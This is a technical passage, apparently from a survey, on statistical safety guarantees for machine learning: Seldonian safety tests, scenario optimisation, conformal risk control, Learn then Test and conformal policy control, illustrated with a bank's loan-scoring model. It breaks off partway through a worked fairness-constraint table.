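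The binomial limit applies only to yes-or-no events, so harms measured by amount, such as money lost or the size of a prediction error, need a different bound. The designer can choose a wide bound that requires a known range or a narrow one that requires approximate normality. Empirical Bernstein bounds are a compromise, since they use both the known range and the measured variance and are valid at any sample size. *Certified Safety Curation* (Haroon and Fleming, 2026) used one to certify the average cost of control policies for simulated robots. Certification succeeded on every run for ten of fifteen tasks, while the measured average cost was within budget on twelve.

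### Rare harms

The t-test fails much more seriously when the harm is rare. Suppose a model causes a dangerous outcome in 1% of cases, the limit is 0.5%, and the safety data contain 100 cases. The chance that none of them shows the outcome is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%. The sample mean and standard deviation are then both 0, so the upper bound on the rate is 0% and the model passes, whatever the limit. The algorithm therefore returns a model with twice the permitted rate of harm in 37% of runs, although its nominal δ is 5%.

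*Confidence Intervals Based on the Modified Chi-Squared Distribution* (2025) describes the same collapse to zero width in the textbook interval for a proportion. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) recommends against intervals based on the central limit theorem when a language model is tested on fewer than a few hundred data points. For rare harms, even a few hundred is not enough, because the accuracy of these intervals depends on the expected number of events. A harm with a rate of 0.2% has about a 37% chance of not appearing in 500 cases.

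The exact upper bound does not have this weakness. When none of 100 cases shows the harm, the bound is 3.0%, so the model fails the 0.5% limit. To pass, the model would need to show no harm in 598 cases, or in about 60,000 under Hoeffding's bound. The choice of bound therefore matters most for severe harms, for which users are likely to set the lowest limits.

### Reusing the safety data

The proof also requires that D₂ not influence the choice of candidate. If the bank skips the split and picks the most accurate model that passes the test on its data, this requirement is violated. An unsafe model may have a 5% chance of passing by luck, and a search through many models tends to find ones that do. Thomas and colleagues show that the failure probability can then be as high as δ times the number of models. With 20 models and δ = 0.05, that product is 1, so the test provides no guarantee.

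Testing one candidate after another on the same safety data causes the same problem the bank had when it kept adjusting λ and retesting. Giguere says the standard algorithm tests only one candidate for this reason.

The bank can test k candidates if it divides δ by k. Each test then fails with probability at most δ/k, so the probability that any of them fails is at most δ. With 1,000 cases, Hoeffding's margin grows from 3.9 percentage points for one candidate to 5.1 for ten and 7.0 for a thousand. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) describes this slow growth, with an error of the order of √(log k / n) for k models chosen without looking at the n test cases. But the paper points out that, in practice, people choose their next model based on earlier results.

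The harm this does depends on what the algorithm learns from each test. If it learns only that a candidate failed, and stops at the first pass, then D₁ alone determines the list of candidates, because each new candidate depends only on D₁ and the number of failures so far. Dividing δ by k is still valid. If the algorithm also sees the measured rate each time, it can adapt the next candidate to the peculiarities of D₂, and the simple correction no longer works. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) proposes a mechanism that protects scientists from false discoveries by revealing only whether a hypothesis passed. An analyst can submit exponentially many false hypotheses before a true one with only a small risk of confirming a false one.

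Reusing a test set many times seems to do less damage in practice than the theory allows. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* cites studies in which popular benchmarks remained informative after years of reuse. It attributes this to the similarity of successive models, so testing many of them gives fewer independent chances of a lucky pass, and it derives tighter bounds for such models. Test set reuse matters for medical software that manufacturers keep updating. *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (2022), which the US Food and Drug Administration supported, addresses this problem.

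### What δ covers

δ limits the share of all runs, including those that end in NSF, that return an unsafe model. A pass with δ = 0.05 therefore does not mean that the returned model is safe with 95% probability. The UMass Amherst tutorial comes close to this misreading when it infers from a bound below zero that the candidate is safe "with high probability".

This is why an algorithm that returns a model in only one run out of ten can meet δ = 0.05 although half of its models are unsafe. In general,

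Pr(unsafe, given that a model came out) ≤ δ / Pr(a model comes out),

which is 0.05/0.10 = 50% for that algorithm. If every candidate lies just above the limit, every returned model is unsafe and the condition still holds.

Haroon and Fleming observed this with a closely related certificate. Their procedure selects recordings for training a simulated robot and certifies, with δ = 0.1, that at most 25% of the selected recordings are unsafe. If the evidence is too weak, it issues no certificate. They repeated the procedure on 2,000 fresh samples in each of many settings, and in every setting at most 7.8% of runs produced a false certificate. For one robot, however, fewer than 1% of runs produced a certificate, and all of those certificates were false. They therefore report an estimate of how often the procedure issues a certificate and the resulting bound on false certificates.

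A bank that expects a model from about half of all runs, and wants at most 5% of returned models to be unsafe, can set δ to 2.5%. The Seldonian Toolkit's documentation recommends plotting how often the algorithm returns a model as well as how often it fails.

The test limits to some extent how unsafe the occasional bad model can be, although the condition itself does not. With 1,000 cases, the exact test passes a model with a true rate just above 10% in about 5% of runs, one with a rate of 11% in about 0.4% of runs, and one with a rate of 12% almost never. So a bad model that passes is probably only slightly over the limit, provided that the safety data are plentiful and representative.

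The guarantee also applies only to the average over cases. Suppose a fifth of good applicants are self-employed, and the model flags 40% of them but only 2.5% of the rest. The overall rate is 10%, so the model is safe by the bank's definition, even though a good applicant who is self-employed is 16 times as likely to lose a loan unfairly. To prevent this, the bank has to add a constraint for self-employed applicants and include enough of them in the safety data to test it.

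The framework gives each constraint its own δ. Thomas and colleagues limit the gap between two groups in both directions, and they give each direction half of δ so that both bounds hold simultaneously. This split is more cautious than necessary for this algorithm, because a candidate has to pass every test, and one that breaks a constraint passes that constraint's test with probability at most δ. If each test uses δ = 5%, the chance of returning a model that breaks any of the constraints is at most 5%. Adding constraints makes refusals more likely, because a safe candidate also has to pass every test.

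### Getting a candidate through the test

Ordinary constrained training would produce a candidate right at the limit, which is safe but almost always fails the test. With a 10% limit and 1,000 cases, a model with a true rate of exactly 10% passes the exact test about 5% of the time, one with a rate of 8.5% about half the time, and one with a rate of 7% about 96% of the time.

Seldonian algorithms therefore make training deliberately pessimistic. The UMass Amherst tutorial uses D₁ to predict the result of the safety test, and considers only models for which

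ĝ + 2 · t · σ̂/√n₂ ≤ 0.

The average ĝ and the standard deviation σ̂ come from D₁, and n₂ is the size of the safety data. Without the factor of 2, this is the bound that the t-test in step 3 would give if D₂ had the same average and standard deviation as D₁. But the search fits the model to D₁, so the harm measured on D₁ tends to be smaller than the true harm. The tutorial doubles the margin to allow for this, and calls the doubling a "hack". With 1,000 good applicants in the safety data, the candidate may flag at most about 7.2% of the good applicants in D₁.

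The penalty methods of the previous section also require the user to guess a margin like this. A Seldonian algorithm's margin is partly a guess too, since the theory doesn't determine the factor of 2. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* uses multipliers of 4 and 2 on two parts of its margin because they worked well in experiments. But unlike with penalty methods, the failure probability stays below δ even if the guess is wrong. A margin that is too small leads to refusals, and one that is too large leads to a less accurate model.

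The safety test also makes penalties less risky. A bank may want as few false positives as possible, not just a rate below 10%. Thomas and colleagues allow for this by adding a penalty with weight λ to the training objective in step 2. In ordinary penalty training, too small a λ can produce an unsafe model. Here the safety test would reject that model, so the user can choose λ purely by how much accuracy they would give up for a further reduction in harm.

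Records in D₂ cannot help to train the model, so moving records there from D₁ narrows the test's margin but produces a less accurate candidate. Thomas and colleagues put 80% of the data in D₂, and Giguere puts half there in an example. UMass Amherst's *Safety Test*, another part of the tutorial, uses 60%, calls the choice arbitrary, and describes the best split as an open question.

Hoag, Kostas and colleagues, in *Seldonian Toolkit*, show these drawbacks on simulated house prices, with the constraint that predictions must be about equally accurate in two postal districts. The Seldonian algorithm returned no model until it had about 1,000 data points, and its models were less accurate than ordinary linear regression. But those models never broke the constraint on new data, whereas ordinary regression always did. The researchers chose this artificial example to make the trade-off visible,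 and they report that the loss of accuracy is often small on real data.

More data make refusals rarer, but slowly, because halving the margin takes four times as many cases. To accept a measured rate of 9% when the limit is 10%, the bank needs about 2,500 good applicants in the safety data with the exact test and about 15,000 with Hoeffding's bound. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (2022) proves for a related algorithm that, under its assumptions, the probability of returning a model approaches one as the amount of data grows. If no model can meet the limit, collecting more data won't prevent refusals.

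The designer still needs a valid bound for every g that the user might enter. Thomas and colleagues also found that their search for a candidate was much slower than ordinary linear regression. This was not a problem in their experiments but might be with very large datasets.

### After a refusal

The algorithm may return NSF ("no solution found") because there is too little data, because the candidate was poor, or because no model can meet the constraints. In Thomas and colleagues' example of the last case, no model can make both the average predictions and the average errors nearly equal across two groups of simulated job applicants. The output doesn't indicate which cause applies, so the user has to find out.

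If the test fails, shuffling the records, splitting them again and rerunning until a model passes destroys the guarantee, because this is another way of testing many candidates on the same data. The bank can still look at the bound itself. If the upper bound on the candidate's false-positive rate was 10.6%, the bank can accept a limit of 11% and use that candidate without a new test, because the bound's validity does not depend on the limit. If it trains a new candidate for the new limit, it needs fresh safety data or a correction for the second attempt.

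Thomas and colleagues intend the framework mainly for situations where a way of making decisions already exists, so the user can keep it after a refusal. *SNPL* (2025), a paper on choosing decision rules from past data, includes a method of this kind, which keeps the current rule if any safety bound fails.

This fallback works best when g compares the new model with the old one. For an insulin pump, the constraint might be that low blood sugar must not occur more often than under the current settings. Keeping those settings satisfies the constraint exactly. With a fixed limit, the fallback may be unsafe. If the bank's old scoring formula flags 15% of good applicants, returning NSF leaves that formula in use, even though the definition g(NSF) = 0 counts the run as safe. Thomas and colleagues also acknowledge that the framework may not suit applications where the algorithm must produce a decision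 and no fallback exists.

They reject the idea that a user with too little data should return to methods without guarantees. One weaker standard they suggest is that nobody else should be able to show from the same data, with high confidence, that the model is unsafe. The two standards differ greatly in small samples. With 100 good applicants, the exact Seldonian test passes a model with at most 4 flags. Under the weaker standard, a model with 15 flags would pass, because 16 are needed to show at the 5% level that the true rate exceeds 10%. The less data a user has, the easier the weaker standard is to meet, because a model passes unless there is enough evidence that it is unsafe.

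Prinster and colleagues raise another limitation, which is that a Seldonian algorithm can certify the model it returns but cannot regulate one that somebody else has trained. The safety test still works on a purchased model if the seller never used the bank's held-out records. But it can only accept or reject the model, not adjust it, and a model that flags 12% of good applicants might need only a slightly different cut-off.

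## Guarantees from prior knowledge or from adjusting a finished model

A Seldonian algorithm assumes very little about the model, but it needs held-out records for its safety test and may return no solution. A designer who already knows something about the problem can sometimes guarantee safety without that test. If a bank has only a finished model, it can sometimes make the model safe by changing how it uses the output.

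### Hard constraints

If the designer can say which models are safe before seeing any data, a hard constraint can limit the algorithm's search to those models. Giguere notes that a standard optimiser such as the simplex algorithm can then do the search. As long as the designer's description is right, every model the algorithm returns is safe whatever the data, so the failure probability is zero.

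Suppose the bank requires that larger savings never raise an applicant's predicted risk. If the model is a weighted sum of the applicant's features, the weight on savings must not be positive, so the algorithm never considers positive values for it. The rule then holds for every applicant, even if a recession changes who applies.

A 10% limit on the false-positive rate does not work this way, because the rate depends on who applies. If a model flags even one combination of features, its false-positive rate is 100% in a population where every good applicant has that combination. Without knowledge of the population, only a model that flags nobody is certain to meet the limit. Neural networks add a further difficulty, since few people could say which weights correspond to acceptable behaviour.

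The designer can also build a limit into the output. An insulin pump might run a neural network and then cap the dose at 5 units, so that no setting of the weights can produce a larger dose. But to guarantee that the patient's blood sugar stays above a safe level, the designer has to know how the patient responds to insulin.

### How much the designer must know about the system

Robotics has the same problem, and researchers there have tried methods that assume varying amounts of prior knowledge. *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2023) surveys methods that aim to keep a cost below a limit at every step. A limit on the average cost isn't enough for a car, for example, because it has to avoid collisions at every step.

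Many of these methods let an ordinary learning algorithm propose an action a and then replace it with the closest action a′ that satisfies

φ(f(s, a′)) ≤ 0.

Here s is the current state, f gives the next state, and φ is a danger score that the designer builds so that the system stays safe as long as φ is at or below zero. If f is inaccurate, the correction may fail to keep the system safe.

With explicit equations for f, the guarantee can be solid but narrow. ShieldNN, for example, overrides unsafe steering commands, but it is designed for one simplified model of how a vehicle moves. ISSA needs only a simulator in which it can try out an action before the robot takes it, but the simulator has to match the real robot.

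Other methods, such as MIND and UAISSA, learn f from recorded data. MIND's guarantee holds only if the learned network matches the real system exactly. UAISSA also estimates the uncertainty of its predictions and gives a probabilistic guarantee, but it needs data on a grid that covers all possible states. With ten grid points per dimension, a six-dimensional system needs a million points and a twelve-dimensional one needs a trillion. Recovery RL learns to recognise dangerous actions from past data but is not guaranteed to recognise all of them, so Zhao and colleagues regard some violations as inevitable.

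They conclude that methods with weaker assumptions give weaker guarantees. Lagrangian methods need almost no knowledge of the system and work on more kinds of robot, but they do not guarantee safety at each step.

Sometimes the designer knows only that safety changes gradually. Kim and colleagues describe algorithms that start from a setting they know is safe and work outwards. A new setting x counts as safe if some tested setting x′ satisfies

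l(x′) − L · distance(x′, x) ≥ h.

Here h is the value that the measure of safety must stay above, l(x′) is a lower confidence bound on the measure at x′, and L is the fastest rate at which the measure can change. If a machine's safety score must stay above 5, a tested setting scores at least 8 and L is 2, then every setting within 1.5 units of the tested one is safe. But if the true L is 4, the score 1.5 units away could be as low as 2. The guarantee therefore depends on L, which the user can rarely check.

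### Chance constraints

Chance-constrained programming allows a condition to fail in a small share of cases. In its simplest form, the problem is to

minimise ℓ(θ), subject to Pr(h(θ, W) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − ε.

ℓ is the loss, W is a random case, such as a future applicant or next month's economy, and h is positive when the decision θ fails in that case. The formula resembles the Seldonian one, but the probability here concerns new cases and not the training data. So ε is a tolerance, like τ, and not a failure probability like δ.

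Suppose the bank wants a cash reserve that covers its loan losses in 95% of months. If monthly losses follow a normal distribution with a mean of €100,000 and a standard deviation of €20,000, the smallest such reserve is 100,000 + 1.645 × 20,000, or about €132,900. This answer is exact, with no sampling error. But if the standard deviation is really €30,000, losses exceed this reserve in about 14% of months.

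The standard method assumes that the user knows W's distribution. Giguere points out how demanding this is when W describes a person, since the user would need the exact joint distribution of all the person's features.

### Samples in place of the distribution

The scenario approach replaces the unknown distribution with N independent observations of W, called scenarios. *Non-convex scenario optimization* (Garatti and Campi, 2024) describes the basic version, in which the algorithm looks for the decision with the lowest objective value among those that work in every observed scenario. The theory then bounds the risk, which is the probability that the decision fails in a new case.

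The smallest cash reserve that would have covered every past month equals the largest loss on record. With 59 independent months, this reserve is too small in more than 5% of future months only if all 59 losses came from the lower 95% of the distribution, which has a probability of at most 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.8%. So the bank can be 95% confident that the reserve covers at least 95% of future months, without assuming any particular distribution. The bank needs no held-out data, because it can use the same records to set the reserve and certify it.

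With more parameters, the decision can adapt more closely to the sample, so the bank needs more scenarios. For convex problems with d parameters, a sufficient number is

N ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/β) + d).

With probability at least 1 − β over the scenarios, the risk is then guaranteed to be at most ε. Here β is the failure probability, written δ above. With ε = β = 0.05 and d = 10 parameters, the formula gives about 520 scenarios. With ten million parameters, which is small for a neural network, it gives 400 million. The exact calculation, which the formula simplifies, requires 311 scenarios for ten parameters, but it still requires about 200 million for ten million parameters, which is not much help.

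### Scenarios without convexity

Neural networks also violate the assumption of convexity. In a convex problem, at most d scenarios determine the solution, and removing the others would not change it. Without convexity, the number of scenarios that determine the solution may have no limit. *A scenario approach for non-convex control design* (2014) gives a counterexample that rules out directly applying the standard theory. According to *Computing Essential Sets for Convex and Non-convex Scenario Problems* (2019), researchers had until recently considered the scenario approach inapplicable to non-convex problems.

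One remedy is to solve the problem first and then count the scenarios that determined the solution. *Wait-and-judge scenario optimization* (Campi and Garatti, 2016) developed this idea for convex problems. Let k be the size of the smallest set of scenarios that would give the same solution by itself. With probability at least 1 − β, the risk is at most ε(k). With 1,000 scenarios and β = 0.05, this bound is 0.45% for k = 0, 2.2% for k = 10 and 13.2% for k = 100. For k = 10, lowering β from 0.05 to one in ten million raises the bound only from 2.2% to 4.1%.

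The original proof assumed that only one irreducible set of scenarios produces the solution. Exceptions are rare in convex problems but common in non-convex ones. Garatti and Campi's 2024 paper proves that the same bound holds without this assumption, so convexity is no longer necessary. The lower bound on the risk does not carry over, and neither does the sharper bound for problems in which k has a known maximum. In general, the user can no longer work out in advance how many records will be enough, and has to solve the problem, count k, and check whether the resulting bound is acceptable.

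The theorem still requires that the algorithm's decision not depend on the order of the scenarios. Adding scenarios in which the decision already works must leave it unchanged, and adding one in which it fails must change it. Ordinary neural network training breaks the second condition, because an additional record usually shifts the weights slightly even if the network already handled it correctly. For the same reason, nearly every record would count towards k, and when k equals N, the bound is 100%, which guarantees nothing. Removing the convexity requirement therefore helps more with problems such as scheduling, where some variables must be whole numbers, than with large networks.

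Counting k exactly can also take a lot of computing. *Scenario optimization with constraint relaxation in a non-convex setup* (Garatti and Campi, 2023) suggests removing satisfied scenarios one at a time, solving the problem again, and restoring any scenario whose removal changes the solution. With 1,000 records, this can take up to 1,000 further runs. The resulting count may be too high, but the bound remains valid.

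The same paper lets the decision fail in some observed scenarios, with a penalty that the user sets. All the failures count towards k. The user can try M different penalties and choose among the solutions, but the probability that any of the bounds is wrong rises to Mβ. If β is one in ten million, trying 1,000 penalties raises that probability to only one in ten thousand.

Giguere regards existing Seldonian algorithms as an instance of scenario approximation, since both replace an unknown distribution with independent samples. Seldonian algorithms certify a model with a test on held-out records, which is valid however many training records influenced the model. The scenario approach uses every record for training, but its guarantee requires a solution that depends on only a few of them. It also covers only conditions that each case either meets or fails, which excludes a limit on the difference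 between two groups' error rates.

### Choosing a cut-off on a finished model

A bank that buys a model from a vendor usually cannot retrain it. But if the model gives each applicant a risk score, the bank can still choose the cut-off above which it rejects applicants. With a higher cut-off, it rejects fewer good applicants but accepts more bad risks. Calibration methods use fresh records to choose settings like this cut-off.

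Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, provide a simple rule. Let Lᵢ(q) be the loss on record i when the cut-off is q, let B be the largest possible loss and let α be the average loss that the user accepts. With n calibration records, choose the lowest cut-off q for which

(L₁(q) + … + Lₙ(q) + B) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

The extra B accounts for the worst possible loss on the next, unseen case. For the bank, the loss is 1 if the model flags a good applicant and 0 if it does not. With 1,000 good applicants and α = 0.1, the rule becomes (flags + 1)/1,001 ≤ 0.1, so the bank takes the lowest cut-off that flags at most 99 of them. The rule can select a cut-off with as few as nine good applicants if that cut-off flags none of them, whereas the exact binomial test from the previous section needs at least 29.

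The guarantee is that the expected loss on the next case is at most α. The proof starts with the hypothetical case where the bank already has the next applicant's record. The bank could then choose the lowest cut-off q′ at which the average loss over all n + 1 records is at most α. If the records are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, each is equally likely to be the new one, so the expected loss on the new one at q′ is also at most α. In practice, the bank sets its cut-off by assuming the worst about the missing record. This cut-off is therefore at least as high as q′, and a higher cut-off can only reduce the loss.

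The last step requires a monotone loss, one that never rises as the setting becomes more cautious. The most cautious setting must also be acceptable. *NL2RCtrl* (2026), which uses the method to build controllers from requirements in ordinary language, states this condition as a loss of at most α in every possible case. The bank meets it because a high enough cut-off flags nobody. The rule falls back on that cut-off when no other qualifies, so the bank always gets a cut-off, though it may not be useful.

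The method does not require a good model or a known distribution, but it does assume that the records are exchangeable, as independent records from one fixed distribution are. This assumption fails if good applicants next year differ from those in the calibration data.

Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the rule on a model that marks which pixels in a gut image belong to a polyp. The loss was the share of polyp pixels that the model missed, and α was 10%. They split the data at random 1,000 times, each time using 1,000 images for calibration and 781 for checking. The average loss was 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points across splits. The average was within the limit, but many individual splits probably exceeded it, partly because the checking images were also a sample. An average loss of 10% could also mean that the model misses the entire polyp in one image out of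 ten, which a doctor might find much worse than missing a tenth of each polyp.

### Losses that do not fall steadily

Some harms are not monotone. Suppose a system removes doubtful claims from a medical answer, and the loss is the share of the remaining claims that are false. If one of four claims is false, the loss is 25%. A stricter filter that also removes a true claim raises the loss to 33%. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that in such cases the expected loss under their rule can be close to the maximum B, whatever α the user chose.

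Their remedy is to replace each record's loss with its worst loss at the current setting or any stricter one. This restores the guarantee but can be very cautious. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) compares this approach with correcting only the average loss in the same way. The corrected average is never higher than the average of the corrected losses, since different records usually have their worst losses at different settings. The original work showed only that this less cautious version is valid in the limit of unlimited data.

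Recent work relies instead on stability, meaning that adding or removing one record should hardly change the chosen setting. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) splits the original proof into two steps, showing that monotone losses make the procedure stable and that stability keeps the expected loss under control. A designer who can establish stability another way therefore does not need monotone losses.

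### Learn then Test

*Learn then Test* (2021) offers a high-probability guarantee and allows losses that are not monotone. The user lists some settings in advance. For each setting, the method tests the hypothesis that the true average loss is above α, and keeps the setting if it rejects that hypothesis. With probability at least 1 − δ, every setting it keeps has a true average loss of at most α, so the user may pick any of them. To correct for the number of tests, the method can run each one at level δ divided by the number of settings.

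*A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) presents this as a way to control a risk however good or bad the original model is. The risk is averaged only over future cases, so the guarantee has the same form as the Seldonian one. With a single setting, the procedure is essentially the Seldonian safety test.

If the bank lists 20 cut-offs and divides δ = 0.05 by 20, a cut-off passes the exact binomial test only if it flags at most 73 of 1,000 good applicants. The bank can do better by testing the cut-offs in a fixed order, from the highest down, and stopping at the first failure. Each test can then use the full 5%, because the method keeps an unsafe cut-off only if the first unsafe one in the list passes its test. The table compares the results for a limit of 10%. The last column assumes no two applicants have the same score.

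| How the bank chooses the cut-off | Most flags allowed in 1,000 | Chance that the true rate is above 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Conformal risk control | 99 | 48% |
| Learn then Test, fixed order | 84 | at most 5% |
| Learn then Test, 20 cut-offs, δ divided by 20 | 73 | at most 0.2% |

### Average guarantees and high-probability guarantees

The first row satisfies its guarantee even though the true rate exceeds the limit almost half the time. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) states that the expected loss in conformal risk control is also an average over the calibration data. Across all possible calibration samples, the true false-positive rate averages 9.99%, with a standard deviation of about 0.9 percentage points.

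Neither kind of guarantee implies the other at the same limit. Suppose an algorithm returns a model with a false-positive rate of at most 10% in 95% of runs. In the remaining 5%, the rate could be 100%, so the average over runs could be as high as 14.5%. A strict enough limit on the average does imply the high-probability guarantee, because by Markov's inequality, a rate that averages at most 0.5% exceeds 10% in at most 5% of runs. The bank could therefore get a high-probability guarantee from conformal risk control by setting α to 0.5%, but it could then flag only 4 of the 1,000 good applicants instead of 84.

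Which guarantee is better depends on who bears the risk. A company that calibrates hundreds of separate systems may care mainly about the total number of people it harms, and the average describes this well. A hospital that calibrates one system and uses it for years will want to know that that system is safe, and an average over samples it never drew gives little assurance of this.

### Conformal policy control

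A cut-off is easy to adjust because it is a single number, and a stricter value has a predictable effect. Many systems have no such setting. A program that proposes new proteins, for instance, may propose one that a laboratory can't make, and no cut-off changes which proteins are feasible. Prinster and colleagues therefore adjust how often the system chooses each action.

Their method, conformal policy control, starts with a safe policy, which the user already trusts, and an optimised policy, which may perform better but may be dangerous. A policy gives the probability of each action in each situation. The method limits the optimised policy to at most b times the probability that the safe policy gives to the same action, and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one:

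new probability ∝ min(optimised probability, b × safe probability).

Suppose the safe policy chooses action A 90% of the time and B 10% of the time, while the optimised policy chooses A 20% of the time and B 80%. A causes harm in 1% of cases and B in 30%. The safe policy causes harm 3.9% of the time and the optimised policy 24.2%. With b = 0.9, the capped values are 0.20 for A and 0.09 for B. After rescaling, the system chooses A 69% of the time and B 31%, and causes harm in exactly 10% of cases. The system matches the safe policy when b is very small and the optimised policy when b is very large.

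The system can draw actions from the optimised policy and reject some of them, drawing again after each rejection. In the example, it keeps every A and about one in nine Bs. It therefore does not have to compute the new probabilities for every possible action, which would be impossible for proteins or sentences.

The user does not know the harm rates, so the method estimates them from records of the safe policy in use. It weights each record by the action's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the safe policy. With b = 0.9, a record of B counts 3.1 times and a record of A counts 0.77 times. The method also adds a weighted worst-case loss for the next, unseen action. It starts with a small cap b and raises it step by step, stopping before the weighted average loss would exceed α. As b rises, the weights become more uneven, so the estimate depends on fewer records.

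Estimating the harm of many policies and choosing the least cautious one that looks safe would favour policies whose harm was underestimated by chance. Repeated safety tests have the same problem. The calibration in conformal policy control accounts for using the same data to estimate harm and to choose the policy.

### What conformal policy control assumes

The safe policy must have a true average loss of at most α, and the user must be able to compute the probability that each policy gives to each action. Both policies must give nonzero probability to the same actions. The mix of situations and the consequences of each action must stay the same. The optimised policy may be trained in any way, and the loss need not be monotone.

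The theorem allows the expected loss to exceed α slightly:

expected loss ≤ α + max(α, B − α) × s.

Here s is the stability measure, the average relative change in b when one record replaces another. If α is 0.1, B is 1 and s is 0.02, the bound is 11.8%. The user therefore needs some idea of s to know how strong the guarantee is. Calculating the exact weights over several rounds of improvement also takes too much computation, so in practice the method treats all earlier policies as a single mixture and estimates the largest possible weight from samples. The theorem does not cover these approximations.

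In one experiment, an algorithm chose which records to learn from in three datasets, and an artificial rule made some records off-limits. With α at 20%, the method kept violations at the target while the prediction error fell. In some cases, the error was lower than without the constraint.

In another experiment, a small language model proposed sequences for an artificial problem that imitates protein design. Without control, more than 80% of its proposals were soon infeasible. With α somewhat above 60%, the controlled version found slightly better sequences than the uncontrolled one, probably because it wasted fewer attempts. Such a limit is reasonable when violations only waste laboratory work, but far too high when they could cause serious harm. A third test, also on an artificial problem, compared the method with a standard optimiser that tries to avoid infeasible points. The optimiser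 alone exceeded the 40% limit at all three settings that Prinster and colleagues tried, and adding their method brought violations well below it.

They also tested a related rule for non-monotone losses by using it to remove false claims from medical answers. The rule kept the average share of false claims at or below every target and retained at least as many true claims as Learn then Test, often many more. The comparison is not quite fair to Learn then Test, which has to leave a wider margin because its guarantee must hold with high probability.

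### Certifying a model and regulating it

Prinster and colleagues say the main difference between their method and Seldonian algorithms is that theirs can make somebody else's unsafe model usable instead of only rejecting it. They do not claim that their average guarantee is better than a high-probability one.

But their method needs a safe policy, while the Seldonian test can decide whether a model passes without one. If the limit is 10%, the bank's old scoring formula cannot serve as the safe policy because it flags 15% of good applicants. The bank would have to find another, such as approving everyone, and that policy provides calibration data only if the bank has used it or recorded what would have happened under it.

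Certifying and regulating can also overlap. The Seldonian framework allows the bank to treat a purchased model's score as one more feature, choose a cut-off using half of its records and test the result on the other half. The bank would then have adjusted somebody else's model and still have a high-probability guarantee. This works because a cut-off is a simple rule that the bank can apply itself. There is no obvious equivalent for a system that writes text or designs molecules, and a cap on the probabilities is a more natural way to limit what such a system does.

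## Practical methods that accept the user's own definition of safety

A guarantee is useful to the bank only if someone there, probably a compliance officer, can state what it should cover. Prinster and colleagues note that Seldonian and conformal methods both let the user set a risk tolerance directly instead of tuning a penalty by trial and error. The user must also be able to define the risk to which that tolerance applies.

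In the Seldonian framework, the designer has to let users define safety themselves, and UMass encourages interfaces that are easy for non-experts to use. Hoag and colleagues point out that the doctors, lawyers and hiring managers who know what counts as harm rarely build the software. The engineers who build it are usually experts in neither the field nor machine learning, so both groups need a definition they can read.

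### Why one average is too few

According to Giguere, the first Seldonian algorithms accepted only the kind of definition used so far, a single average minus a tolerance:

g(θ) = E[H | C] − τ.

H is the quantity measured on each record, and C is the condition that selects records. The safety test then has to bound only one mean.

Even estimating a gap between two groups requires a workaround. The algorithm can pair men with women at random and average the difference in the model's outputs across pairs. With 1,000 men and 200 women in the safety data, this gives 200 pairs and leaves 800 men unused.

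Ratios are harder to handle because no score for individual applicants or pairs of applicants averages to the ratio of two rates. The 80% rule on disparate impact, also called the four-fifths rule, uses such a ratio.

Giguere's dissertation states this rule in two ways. The chapter that introduces the interface compares false-positive rates, while the background chapter and the experiments compare the rates at which the model gives each group a positive prediction. The usual legal test compares selection rates, which for a lender are the shares of each group that get a loan. The two versions can give different results. Suppose 70% of men and 50% of women would repay a loan, and a bank approves all of them and 20% of those who would not. If "positive" means "approved", both groups have a false-positive rate of 20%, so the model easily passes the first version. But the bank approves 76% of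 men and 60% of women, a ratio of 0.79, which fails the legal test.

The bank can express the rule without a ratio. If W and M are the approval rates for women and men, then W/M ≥ 0.8 is equivalent to 0.8M − W ≤ 0, which the pairing trick can handle. A second constraint covers the reverse case. Giguere's conclusion that the single-average form cannot express the rule is therefore true only of the ratio itself. Fairlearn also accepts limits on ratios, though only relative to the overall rate, according to Seldonian ML.

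Other definitions are harder to rearrange this way. For example, treatment equality compares two ratios of errors, and multiplying them out leaves products of rates. Even when the algebra is easy, a compliance officer should not have to do it to use the algorithm.

### From typed text to a bound

Metevier, Giguere and colleagues (2019), in *Offline Contextual Bandits with High Probability Fairness Guarantees*, introduced an algorithm called RobinHood that lets users construct their own fairness definitions. It learns a decision rule from records of past decisions. Giguere's dissertation gives the general form of the definitions:

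g(θ) = f(φ₁(θ), …, φₖ(θ)), where φⱼ(θ) = E[hⱼ(Z, θ) | cⱼ(Z, θ)].

Z is one record, and each term φⱼ is the average of a quantity hⱼ over the records that meet a condition cⱼ. The user chooses f, which can combine the terms using addition, subtraction, multiplication, division, absolute values, maxima and minima. With one term and f(φ) = φ − τ, this reduces to the earlier form.

The safety test then works as follows:

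1. The user types the formula for g and chooses δ.
2. A parser turns the text into a tree. The leaves are numbers and terms, and each branching point is an operation, such as a division.
3. For each term, the algorithm selects the safety records that meet the condition and computes a confidence interval for the average. With k terms, each interval may miss the true value with probability at most δ/k.
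4. The algorithm combines the intervals up the tree until it has an interval for g.
5. The upper end of that interval is the bound U, and the candidate passes if U ≤ 0.

The rules in step 4 come from interval arithmetic, which computes the smallest and largest results the inputs allow. If x lies between a and b, and y between c and d, then x − y lies between a − d and b − c. If all four numbers are positive, x/y lies between a/d and b/c. If the denominator's interval contains zero, the quotient is unbounded, so the model fails unless another part of the formula bounds the result.

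*Constructing Constraint Objectives for Common Fairness Definitions*, an appendix to the RobinHood paper, proves that the combined interval is valid. If every term lies inside its own interval, then g must lie inside the combined one. As with repeated safety tests, dividing δ by k keeps the probability that any interval misses its term at or below δ. So the algorithm's designer doesn't need a new proof for each formula a user types.

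### The four-fifths rule, worked through

Suppose the safety data contain 1,000 women and 1,000 men, and the candidate approves 560 of the women and 600 of the men. The bank types

g = 0.8 − min(W/M, M/W)

and sets δ to 5%. There are two terms, so each interval gets 2.5%. The table uses intervals based on Student's t-test.

| Part of the formula | Measured value | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| W, women's approval rate | 56% | 52.5% to 59.5% |
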